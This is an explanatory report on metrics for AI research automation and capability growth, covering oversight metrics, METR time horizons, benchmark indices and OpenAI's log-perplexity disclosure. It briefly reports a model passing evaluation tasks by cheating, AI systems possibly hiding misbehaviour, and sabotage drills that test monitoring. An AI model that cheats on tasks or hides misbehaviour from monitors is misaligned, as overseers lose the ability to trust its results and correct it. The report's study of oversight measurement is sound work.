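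Details from the pilot could leak to competitors or criminals, and a developer that has to share its test results might avoid tests likely to reveal a problem. The proposed remedies were a small team with strict security and assurances about how officials would use the results, perhaps including protection from liability. Those assurances might keep a cooperative company testing, but a voluntary scheme can do little about a company that doesn't want to find problems.

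### What each user could do with a figure

Regulators often learn what a model can do when its developer announces it. With a month's notice, they could start drafting guidance before the release. They could also use figures on compute to identify which developers are likely to have the most capable models next, and so decide whom to inspect first.

Legislators have to choose numbers. Suppose a parliament wanted to require that people review at least 30% of the code that AI writes for new models. If it did not know how much of that code people review today, it could not tell whether the law would change nothing or nearly halt research.

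Outside researchers could replace some of their guesses with data. For example, Thomas Kwa's estimate of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers depends mostly on the fraction of their time they spent on code before AI, and he was very unsure of that figure. Anthropic could supply it if it has records of how researchers spent their time before its staff began using AI heavily. Later records would still help with similar estimates about newer models.

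With a public measure of AI progress, people could check what executives and politicians say about AI, as they can check a minister's claim that prices have stopped rising. Someone deciding how much to worry about AI now has to choose between an executive who says progress is dangerously fast and another who disagrees. A public measure could show who was wrong about the speed, though it would not settle how much danger is acceptable.

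Regulators want detailed data quickly, researchers want a definition that stays the same for years, and the public wants a headline figure. Inflation statistics satisfy all three groups with one headline rate and detailed tables. Much of the detail about AI development is commercially sensitive, so detailed AI statistics may have to go to fewer people.

### Three targets and fourteen metrics

Existing reporting rules produce little such data. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), mandatory frameworks either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators to report. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes indicators for the extent of AI research automation and its effects on AI progress and oversight.

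The extent of automation is how much of the research AI carries out, from suggesting a hypothesis to running whole projects. Chan and colleagues want to know the overall speed of progress and whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research. Safety research may fall behind because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

By their definition, oversight requires people to understand the research process and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI's work for errors. A company can have plenty of skilled reviewers and good monitoring tools and still have a wide oversight gap, because using them takes time and money.

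More automation could narrow or widen the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which its employees would not accept for themselves. But agents can also produce work faster than people can read it, and researchers who no longer do hands-on work may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, in four groups:

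- The five experimental metrics are AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams on such tasks; drills in which a model tries to sabotage research and the company's monitoring has to catch it; tests for misaligned behaviour; and yearly improvements in compute efficiency.
- The two survey metrics are staff views on how much AI helps them and the role of AI in high-stakes decisions.
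- The three operational metrics are how researchers spend their time, how many defects AI-generated work contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research.
- The four organisational metrics are the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, how the company divides its compute between activities, compute's share of research spending, and a list of what AI may do without human approval.

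The table covers the eight that would probably be most useful to outsiders, with the ratings from Chan and colleagues.

| Metric | What it shows | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | What AI could automate | High | Low | Real research is messier than a test |
| Compute efficiency | How much less compute achieves the same score each year | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Bigger training runs can look like better methods |
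| Staff views | Where AI helps, and which teams gain most | High | Low | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | How much the company relies on AI's judgement | Low to moderate | High | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Whether people are moving from doing the work to directing and checking AI | Moderate | Low to moderate | Hours do not measure quality |
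| Defects in AI-generated work | How well review is working | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Nobody can count defects they miss |
| Division of compute | Whether more compute is going to AI working inside the company | Moderate to high | High | Companies may classify uses differently |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether AI is replacing labour | High | Moderate | Chip prices also affect it |

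The sensitivity ratings cover embarrassment and employees' privacy as well as trade secrets. Of the other six metrics, Chan and colleagues rate three as low to moderate (team comparisons, sabotage drills and misalignment tests) and three as moderate to high (subversion incidents, headcount and permission lists).

None of the experimental metrics rates above "low to moderate", while most of the metrics about what happens inside the company rate higher. Four of the fourteen track how much oversight takes place, through decisions, time, defects and headcount, and only the time metric rates below "moderate to high". If companies choose what to publish, the public will probably learn a lot about test scores and much less about oversight.

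Some of these metrics can move without any change in automation. Compute's share of research spending is

share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100.

If a company spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else, compute's share of its spending is 75%. If chip prices double and it buys the same number, that share rises to 86%, although AI is doing no more of the work. Headcount is also hard to interpret, because people may become more valuable while AI can do most but not all of the work. A company might keep hiring until shortly before it needed far fewer researchers.

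Compute efficiency is less objective than it sounds, because measured gains depend partly on the size of the training run. A developer's efficiency doubles if it needs half as much compute as last year to reach the same score, but some methods help more in larger runs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times that size. A company that only made its training runs bigger could therefore appear to have developed a better method.

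The choice between tests and surveys involves a similar compromise. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, five participants preferred measuring how much AI tools improve researchers' productivity to testing agents that work alone. Measuring productivity is closer to actual practice, but people's own estimates of their speedup are unreliable, as METR's early 2025 trial showed. Controlled comparisons are better evidence, though they require recruiting and paying skilled people, and the results are hard to compare over time because people's skills differ.

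### Reading two metrics together

Chan and colleagues think the metrics are most useful in combination. They would be particularly concerned if AI were used more in high-stakes decisions while the defects in its work also increased.

A company could measure AI's role in decisions by adding a short survey to the approval process for decisions such as launching a training run or dividing compute between teams. Staff would report whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes, and what oversight the AI had received. To measure defects, the company would examine a random sample of AI-generated code changes, analyses and training-run monitoring records.

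Suppose a company makes 50 such decisions a quarter. At first it adopts AI's recommendation largely unchanged in 10 of them, and 2% of sampled AI work contains a serious defect. A year later the figures are 30 decisions and 4%. If the AI work behind those decisions has the same defect rate as the sample, the expected number of decisions resting on defective work has risen sixfold, from 0.2 a quarter (about one every fifteen months) to 1.2.

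Either figure alone would be less worrying. The company might have been right to delegate more if AI's role in decisions had tripled while defects became rarer under equally careful review. If defects had doubled but people still did the analysis behind every major decision, the only damage would probably be wasted work.

The defect rate can also mislead by itself. If 4% of the work is defective and reviewers miss half of the defects, the company records 2%, so a company could halve its recorded rate by reviewing less carefully. Chan and colleagues would therefore also record how severe each defect was, what review the work had received, and when somebody found the defect. The timing matters because a defect caught in review is a sign that oversight is working, while one found after the code is in use was either missed in review or never reviewed.

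Collecting these two metrics would take effort. Chan and colleagues recommend the survey of decisions as one of the easiest ways to start tracking oversight, yet rate its feasibility only low to moderate. Asking the questions is easy, but the company first has to define what counts as a high-stakes decision. If it can choose its own definition, it can leave out decisions it would rather not discuss.

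### Indicators that may not settle the argument

In July 2025 CSET held a workshop on AI research automation with people from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) lists the indicators the workshop produced. Some concern AI's broad abilities, some are benchmarks of AI research skills, and the rest are signs of what is happening inside companies.

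They mark three indicators as both especially valuable and especially feasible: the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of progress in AI research such as compute efficiency, and researchers' own impressions. They mark benchmarks for engineering and for running experiments as feasible but not as especially valuable. AI's ability to do messy tasks, its ability to learn on the job, and the size and sophistication of the tasks companies delegate to it are valuable but harder to measure.

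The CSET list overlaps with the fourteen metrics but covers oversight much less. Chan and colleagues devote separate metrics to sabotage drills, defects and subversion incidents, while the CSET list mentions human review mainly as a sign of how much people delegate. The CSET list does include the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one, which none of the fourteen metrics covers. Chan and colleagues consider compute's share of spending one of the easier metrics to collect, but Toner and colleagues mark the distribution of research spending as neither especially feasible nor especially valuable.

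Toner and colleagues sort the research benchmarks into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting a research programme's direction. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Full automation requires all four, so the clearest evidence might arrive only shortly before it happens. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to move between the lower levels as a partial substitute for the missing benchmarks.

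Toner and colleagues are also cautious about forcing companies to report. Participants with government experience said that developers were willing to share information informally, and that a strict legal duty could put lawyers in charge of what the company says. Mulani and Whittlestone raised a similar concern. Informal sharing may well suit a regulator, but it doesn't inform the public, and a company can stop whenever the answers become uncomfortable. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could report in detail to the government and in general terms to the public. They also favour protection for whistleblowers, since existing laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct and much of what might alarm an employee is legal.

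Their most important finding is about what the evidence can prove. Experts at the workshop disagreed about the future partly because they had different ideas of how AI research works:

- In an explosion, each improvement helps AI make the next, and progress keeps accelerating.
- In a fizzle, AI takes over more and more of the research, but each improvement becomes harder to find and capabilities level off.
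- In the Amdahl's law model, which takes its name from a rule about computer performance, the steps that AI can't automate limit the speed of the whole.
- In the expanding pie model, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

A simple version of Amdahl's law shows why these are hard to tell apart. If AI does a share p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research can become at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. The limit is tenfold when p is 90% and twentyfold when it is 95%. At 100%, human labour no longer sets a limit, although a shortage of chips still might. The step from 95% to 100% would look small on a chart of automation but could matter more than all the automation before it. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that most of their own metrics record automation only after it has happened.

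People on both sides can also explain away evidence against their view. Suppose AI is bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress concludes that AI lacks general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames the software tools and predicts that AI will soon catch up. If AI takes over more research tasks, the first person can say that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, and that the next ones will be harder. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before does not settle this, because an explosion and a fizzle could both begin that way.

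Figures can still make some forecasts less plausible. The expanding pie model gains support if researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI cannot do, and loses it if the list of tasks left to people shrinks for several years and nothing replaces them. But this evidence accumulates slowly, and a government may have to act before it is conclusive.

Uncertainty about the forecasts is a reason to include measures that are useful whichever one is right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the question of what minimal set of capability indicators developers should report. Capability figures are essential for judging the speed of progress, but their implications depend heavily on which forecast one believes. The number of serious defects that get past human review is easier to act on. If AI is about to accelerate, a rising number shows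 that the company is losing control of its research at an especially dangerous time. If progress is about to level off, the company still has faulty code to fix.

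## Measuring how fast AI capability improves

Measuring how fast AI is improving requires scores for old and new models on the same scale, but ordinary benchmarks rarely stay useful long enough to provide one. In 2020 GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from history to computer science. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but two years later GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2%. The slowdown was mostly due to the exam itself. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

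METR, Epoch AI and OpenAI have each tried to get around this problem. METR measures the difficulty of tasks in human working time, which has no maximum. Epoch AI links dozens of benchmarks statistically, so new ones can replace those that are exhausted. Since November 2026, OpenAI has promoted a measure that uses text prediction instead of tasks.

### METR's time horizon

METR paid programmers to do a set of tasks, timed them, and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. The easiest tasks, such as answering a question about programming language syntax, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. In 2025 no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the newest models, so METR combined three sets of tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress;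 Everyone's Misreading It*.

For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, b describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points has b = 1 and H = 4 hours, so the model would fail half of the tasks that take a person four hours and can't be relied on for them. Its horizon at an 80% success rate is only one hour. H doesn't measure how long the model works, since it may finish a task much faster than a person would.

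A rate of progress comes from comparing horizons:

doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(new horizon ÷ old horizon)

GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 had one of about three hours in August 2025. That is a 45-fold increase, or 5.5 doublings, in 29 months, so the horizon doubled every 5.3 months on average. Six months after GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, which is two more doublings at three months each. This looks like a clear acceleration.

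But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true value is 5 hours, the horizon was doubling every eight months after GPT-5, which is slower than before. If it is 66 hours, the horizon was doubling about every six weeks. Both figures treat GPT-5's horizon as exact, though it is uncertain too. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR wrote of the measurement, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

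The interval is so wide because METR has too few tasks that the best models fail. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs short tasks that the model usually completes and long ones that it usually doesn't. Suppose the earlier model, which completes 80% of one-hour tasks, now completes half of the 16-hour tasks, which gives it a horizon of 16 hours. If it completed 60% of them instead, which would take only one more success in a set of ten, the fitted horizon would rise to about 50 hours. METR fits its curve to far more data, but Joel Becker, who works there, described a similar sensitivity. He told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, which he recalled as 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20 hours.

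Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but they are hard to get. The most difficult tasks in the set take people about 30 hours. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Finding people is probably a bigger obstacle than money, because an experienced programmer would need four free weeks, and Lee expects that many would have to quit their jobs. By the time METR had timed enough people, the models might have improved again.

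Cheating has since made horizon estimates even less certain. In June 2026 METR gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had passed some tasks by cheating, that is, without doing them as intended. The estimate was 11.3 hours with those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which is equivalent to a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

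It is hard to say whether a task on which the model cheats should count as a success or a failure. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown, but counting it as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. A company deciding whether to use the model for programming would probably want the lower figure, while an official worried about what the model is capable of would want to know how high the true figure might be. A rule that uses time horizons has to specify the scoring in advance, or the developer and the regulator will each pick the figure that suits them.

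Critics also question whether the tasks resemble real work. The Indian Express quotes Nathan Witkin, an AI researcher, who argued in January that the method's problems left it "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". The tasks cover only programming and AI research. Each comes with clear instructions and an automatic scoring rule, and none requires dealing with other people. METR rated the "messiness" of tasks in two of its sets on a scale of 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found that its results were fairly consistent across the levels of messiness in its tasks, but none of those tasks were very messy.

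Using tidy tasks doesn't necessarily distort measurements of speed. If models' time horizon on messy work is always a tenth of their horizon on tidy work, both horizons double at the same rate. But if the gap widens, for instance because developers train their models on tidy tasks that a computer can score, METR's doubling time would be shorter than the one that matters for real research. "Totally useless" still seems too harsh for a measure that tracked models from two-second tasks to three-hour ones. Twofold or threefold errors hardly matter over that range, though they are a serious problem for judging whether progress sped up last spring.

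### Combining benchmarks into an index

Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, draws on nearly 40 benchmarks. It assumes that each model has a single level of ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which is how sharply scores rise with ability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that most closely reproduce all the known scores. The size of a point and the position of zero are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets them by convention.

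A shared scale makes it possible to compare models that are too far apart for any single test to compare reliably. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. On the easy one, an old model scores 50% and a middle one 88%, a gap of 2 units. On the hard one, the middle model scores 12% and a new one 50%, another gap of 2 units. The new model is therefore 4 units above the old one. Comparing the old and new models directly would have been nearly useless, because the new model would score 98% on the easy benchmark and the old one 2% on the hard benchmark, and at those extremes a few faulty questions could hide the difference.

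Anthropic's version, the AECI, includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Each index can still show whether models are improving faster than before on its own scale.

The simplest way to measure the rate of improvement is to plot each model's score against its date and fit a straight line. The line's slope is the number of points gained per year. To test for an acceleration, one fits two lines that meet at a chosen date, the breakpoint, and compares their slopes. The speed-up is r₂ ÷ r₁, where r₁ is the slope before the breakpoint and r₂ is the slope after it.

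The result depends heavily on where one puts the breakpoint. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published fits with several breakpoints. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a speed-up of about 1.9 times. With the break at Opus 4.6, the next Opus model, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, a speed-up of about 4.3 times. The slope after the break more than doubled between the two fits because the later breakpoint left only a couple of months of data for the second line, and Mythos Preview's large jump dominated them.

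On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scored roughly 153 and Mythos Preview roughly 161. That eight-point gain took two months, compared with about six at the old rate. This is good evidence of a jump, but two months is too short to establish a new yearly rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. Fitting the trend to every model, rather than only to those that set a new high, would include Opus 4.7 and show a smaller acceleration. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue. METR's later estimate of 1.9 was better founded in this respect because it drew on newer models.

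The choice of breakpoint could decide whether a rule applied. Anthropic would have stayed under a threshold of twice its earlier rate with one breakpoint and far exceeded it with the other. A rule can avoid this problem by specifying in advance which two periods to compare. A researcher studying the past can't do that, since people usually start looking for a breakpoint after seeing a jump. The next best option is to publish the results for every plausible breakpoint, as Anthropic did in part, and to distrust any headline based on only one.

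A deeper objection is that the formula above determines how far apart the models are. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the test's designers chose the spacing. Another reasonable formula could rank the models in the same order with different gaps, and the claim "twice as fast" depends on those gaps. The essay adds that both the ECI and the time horizon appeared to accelerate in 2024. The two measures may share the same distortion, since developers build models with benchmarks in mind and researchers build benchmarks around what models can nearly do, but people tend to treat them as independent evidence.

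This objection weakens claims of gradual acceleration more than claims of a sudden jump. Stretching one end of a scale can turn a straight line into a gentle curve, so a gradual acceleration over several years might be an artefact. Stretching can't easily produce a sharp bend at a particular model, unless the mix of benchmarks changed at the same time. The jump at Mythos Preview is therefore harder to explain away, although its exact size still depends on the formula.

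### Log-perplexity

Log-perplexity measures how badly a pretrained model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures from GPT-3.5 onward, argued that developers should use the measure to compare their models, and proposed limits based partly on it. He thinks of a model as a compressor, because the better it predicts a text, the less extra information must be stored to reconstruct it.

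For a text of N tokens, the formula is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. The negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 1.609, and their average, 0.80, is the log-perplexity. A model that was certain and right every time would score 0.

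Perplexity is e^L. According to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.76 is a perplexity of e^0.76, or 2.14. With base-2 logarithms, it would be 1.69.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
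|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later model (not named) | about 0.76 | 2.14 | New results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

These differences look tiny because they are averages. Most tokens in a program, such as closing brackets, are easy to predict, and both good and bad models get them right. The improvement comes from the few tokens that require understanding what the program is for. The model at 0.76 could compress the same code into about a sixth less space than GPT-4 could.

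Pachocki's main argument for the measure is that it stays useful as models improve. Comparing GPT-2 with a modern model on either era's benchmarks would reveal little, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout. The measure also responds to better methods as well as bigger training runs, which is an advantage over counting compute, as one METR employee argued in a personal capacity. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has since given this point some support, writing that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, in many cases far fewer, including models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

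Even so, the measure has held up less well than this suggests. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code is a poor indication of what GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do, given what OpenAI trained them on. He chose this measure because OpenAI now relies on it most. The text must stay out of training because models predict memorised text unusually well, a finding that *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* traces to 2019. If the snapshot leaked into the training data, the score would fall even though the model had become no more capable.

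### Comparing one company with another

Pachocki lists the difficulty of comparing developers first among the measure's problems. They test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data. They also divide text into tokens differently, and that alone can change the score. A tokenizer, the program that does the dividing, may pack more or less text into each token, and longer tokens are harder to guess. Converting the score to bits per byte removes this effect:

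bits per byte = L ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

A log-perplexity of 0.76 is 1.10 bits per token, or 0.27 bits per byte if the average token covers four bytes (roughly four characters of code). Another company's model might compress the same text equally well with five-byte tokens. Its log-perplexity would then be 0.95, which would make it look closer to GPT-3.5 than to OpenAI's model.

Microsoft avoided the problems of different tokenizers and different test texts. Its MAI-2 Base model already used the same tokenizer as OpenAI, and OpenAI gave Microsoft permission to test the model on its snapshot. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 (a perplexity of 2.27, or 1.18 bits per token) and described the model as in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-2 Base is apparently the model that Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips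 da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) calls MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft pretrained on 16,000 Nvidia chips in 38 days during August and September.

If the comparison is fair, Microsoft's base model was close to one that OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Both models were tested on the same text with the same tokenizer, but their training data could still differ. A model trained on more code, or on code in a style like OpenAI's, would do better on this test without being better at biology or law. Suleyman called the access to OpenAI's test set a special case, and suggested that industry-wide comparisons would need other test sets and might have to use bits per byte.

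### The unknown floor

No model can reach a log-perplexity of 0, because some of what programmers write is arbitrary, such as whether they call a variable "total" or "sum". Every text has a lowest achievable score, but Pachocki says nobody knows what it is.

This makes the rate of progress hard to read from the curve. Between GPT-4 and the model that produced new mathematics, log-perplexity fell by 0.15. That drop removed about a quarter of GPT-4's avoidable error if the floor is 0.3, and about half if the floor is 0.6. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, the curve will flatten while each small reduction brings a larger increase in intelligence. A limit on how fast log-perplexity may fall could then become less restrictive just as the gains became more important.

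The link between the score and actual abilities is similarly loose. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This forecast would be hard to disprove, because almost any impressive result might count. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. thezvi accepts that the breakthroughs in mathematics followed the upgrade to a model at 0.76, but doubts that this shows the lower score caused them, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

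The discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* quotes an older version of this complaint, a comment that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard test text. People were impressed because it could learn a task from a few examples, which the score didn't reflect. Pachocki would agree that the score could not have predicted this ability. He argues that new abilities have kept arriving as the score fell, so a large fall is a reason to look for them, even if nobody knows what they will be. The history he gives supports this modest claim reasonably well.

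### Gains after pretraining

The most serious limitation is that log-perplexity doesn't measure capability gained after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and so can letting it reason at length before it answers. Pachocki concedes this too.

thezvi observes that in OpenAI's own figures, log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from four minutes to about six hours. Someone relying on log-perplexity alone would have concluded that OpenAI had nearly stopped making progress.

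On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the centre of his reply to OpenAI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to it as the basis for a limit. He set OpenAI's figures beside scores on Anthropic's index, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

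| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in log-perplexity but by 22 points on the index. That is about 17 months of progress at 15.5 points a year, the rate Anthropic fitted to its own models before Mythos Preview. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit based on log-perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

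Pachocki's partial answer is that pretraining creates abilities and later training draws them out, so log-perplexity measures what a model could be made to do. GPT-4 was already good enough at prediction to reason usefully step by step, and OpenAI then spent years developing that ability into reasoning models. Kaplan's table is compatible with this account. But people outside the company are affected by the abilities that developers have drawn out, and o3 was more useful and potentially more dangerous than GPT-4o, whatever their underlying similarities. Pachocki proposes using perplexity alongside other measurements, which is much easier to defend than using it alone.

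The two measures are more informative together. If a developer's index score rises while its log-perplexity stays flat, the gains come from later training. If log-perplexity also falls, the base models are improving, and later training will start from a stronger model. OpenAI seems to have moved from the first situation to the second in 2026. thezvi dates the change to GPT-5.3 and describes a huge improvement by GPT-6.2 and a further gap between that model and the next internal one.

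OpenAI attributes most of the steep fall in 2026 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. It also says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The curve doesn't show how much of the fall is due to each cause.

### Could the shape be an artefact?

According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord, who also writes about trends in AI, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out text is small. Every model is tested on the same text, so an unlucky choice of text should affect them all in roughly the same way. The choice would matter more if the text happened to resemble the code on which the newest models were trained.

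A change of tokenizer may also distort the graph. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer with about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI moved to one with about 200,000 for GPT-4o. thezvi mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this change. A larger vocabulary generally packs more text into each token, which raises log-perplexity even if the model compresses equally well. Without a correction, the models after GPT-4 would be better than they look, and part of the flat stretch would be an artifact of the new tokenizer. This would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the whole series in bits per byte, which would reveal nothing about the code.

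Supporters of the disclosure reply that imperfect figures are still useful. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and said she hoped other companies would publish theirs. thezvi argues that comparisons between companies can wait, because the change in each company's score from one model to the next matters most at first. Differences between companies' tokenizers and test texts have little effect on that comparison as long as each company keeps its own fixed.

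Since OpenAI published its figures, Microsoft has given a single score and Anthropic has released a whole curve with Kaplan's reply. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model shows a large drop in loss and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's index. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had apparently not published any figures by early December.

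Anthropic's loss curve doesn't show whether its models are ahead of OpenAI's. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Comparing heights would require scoring the models in bits per byte on a text that no developer had trained on. The text would also have to be broader than one company's code, and somebody would have to replace it regularly, since each test gives developers another chance to learn what is in it.

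## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI, and how it is supervised

A rising capability score doesn't show whether people or AI systems did the research behind it. On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research Claude does, how well people can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic said it would update the figures regularly. OpenAI had released its own figures eleven days before Anthropic did.

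### Epoch AI's automation levels

Anthropic borrowed its scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Its task descriptions are too broad for AI research. The first one for research computer scientists, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could cover nearly everything they do. Epoch AI therefore listed more than sixty tasks done at frontier developers, in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It split a task in two whenever AI might automate one part much sooner than the other.

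Epoch AI then rated, on a scale from 0 to 5, how far current AI automates each task. In Anthropic's figures, these ratings appear as automation levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | Looks things up, suggests ideas, polishes text | The same work as before |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Most of the work, and review of everything |
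| AL3 | Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| AL4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Suppose a researcher wonders whether removing duplicate text from the training data would improve a model. At AL3 she has Claude write a filter, reads it, has Claude start two small training runs, and decides what the results mean. At AL4 she asks Claude the question, and it returns a filter, two finished runs and an answer for her to check. At AL5 Claude would have noticed the duplicates, tested a filter and put it into use without her.

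Epoch AI and Anthropic define the top level slightly differently. Epoch AI's definition allows "little or no human involvement", while Anthropic's AL5 has no human in the loop, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A task that someone glances at before it goes ahead might therefore be level 5 for Epoch AI but AL4 for Anthropic.

### From work records to a percentage

Epoch AI rated kinds of task by its own judgement, and calls the results quite subjective. Anthropic applied the scale to work its staff and models had actually done. It started from internal records, including Slack messages and other documents. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, researchers sampled 20% of activities each week in July 2026, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Once every task has a level, the share of work that AI leads is

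share led = total weight of tasks at AL4 or above ÷ total weight of all tasks.

The measured share of AI-led research depends heavily on how tasks are weighted. If Claude leads five one-hour tasks in a week while people do five eight-hour tasks, Claude has led half of the tasks, but those tasks make up only 11% of the hours. Counting tasks is easier, but it gives correcting a chart label the same weight as designing a training run.

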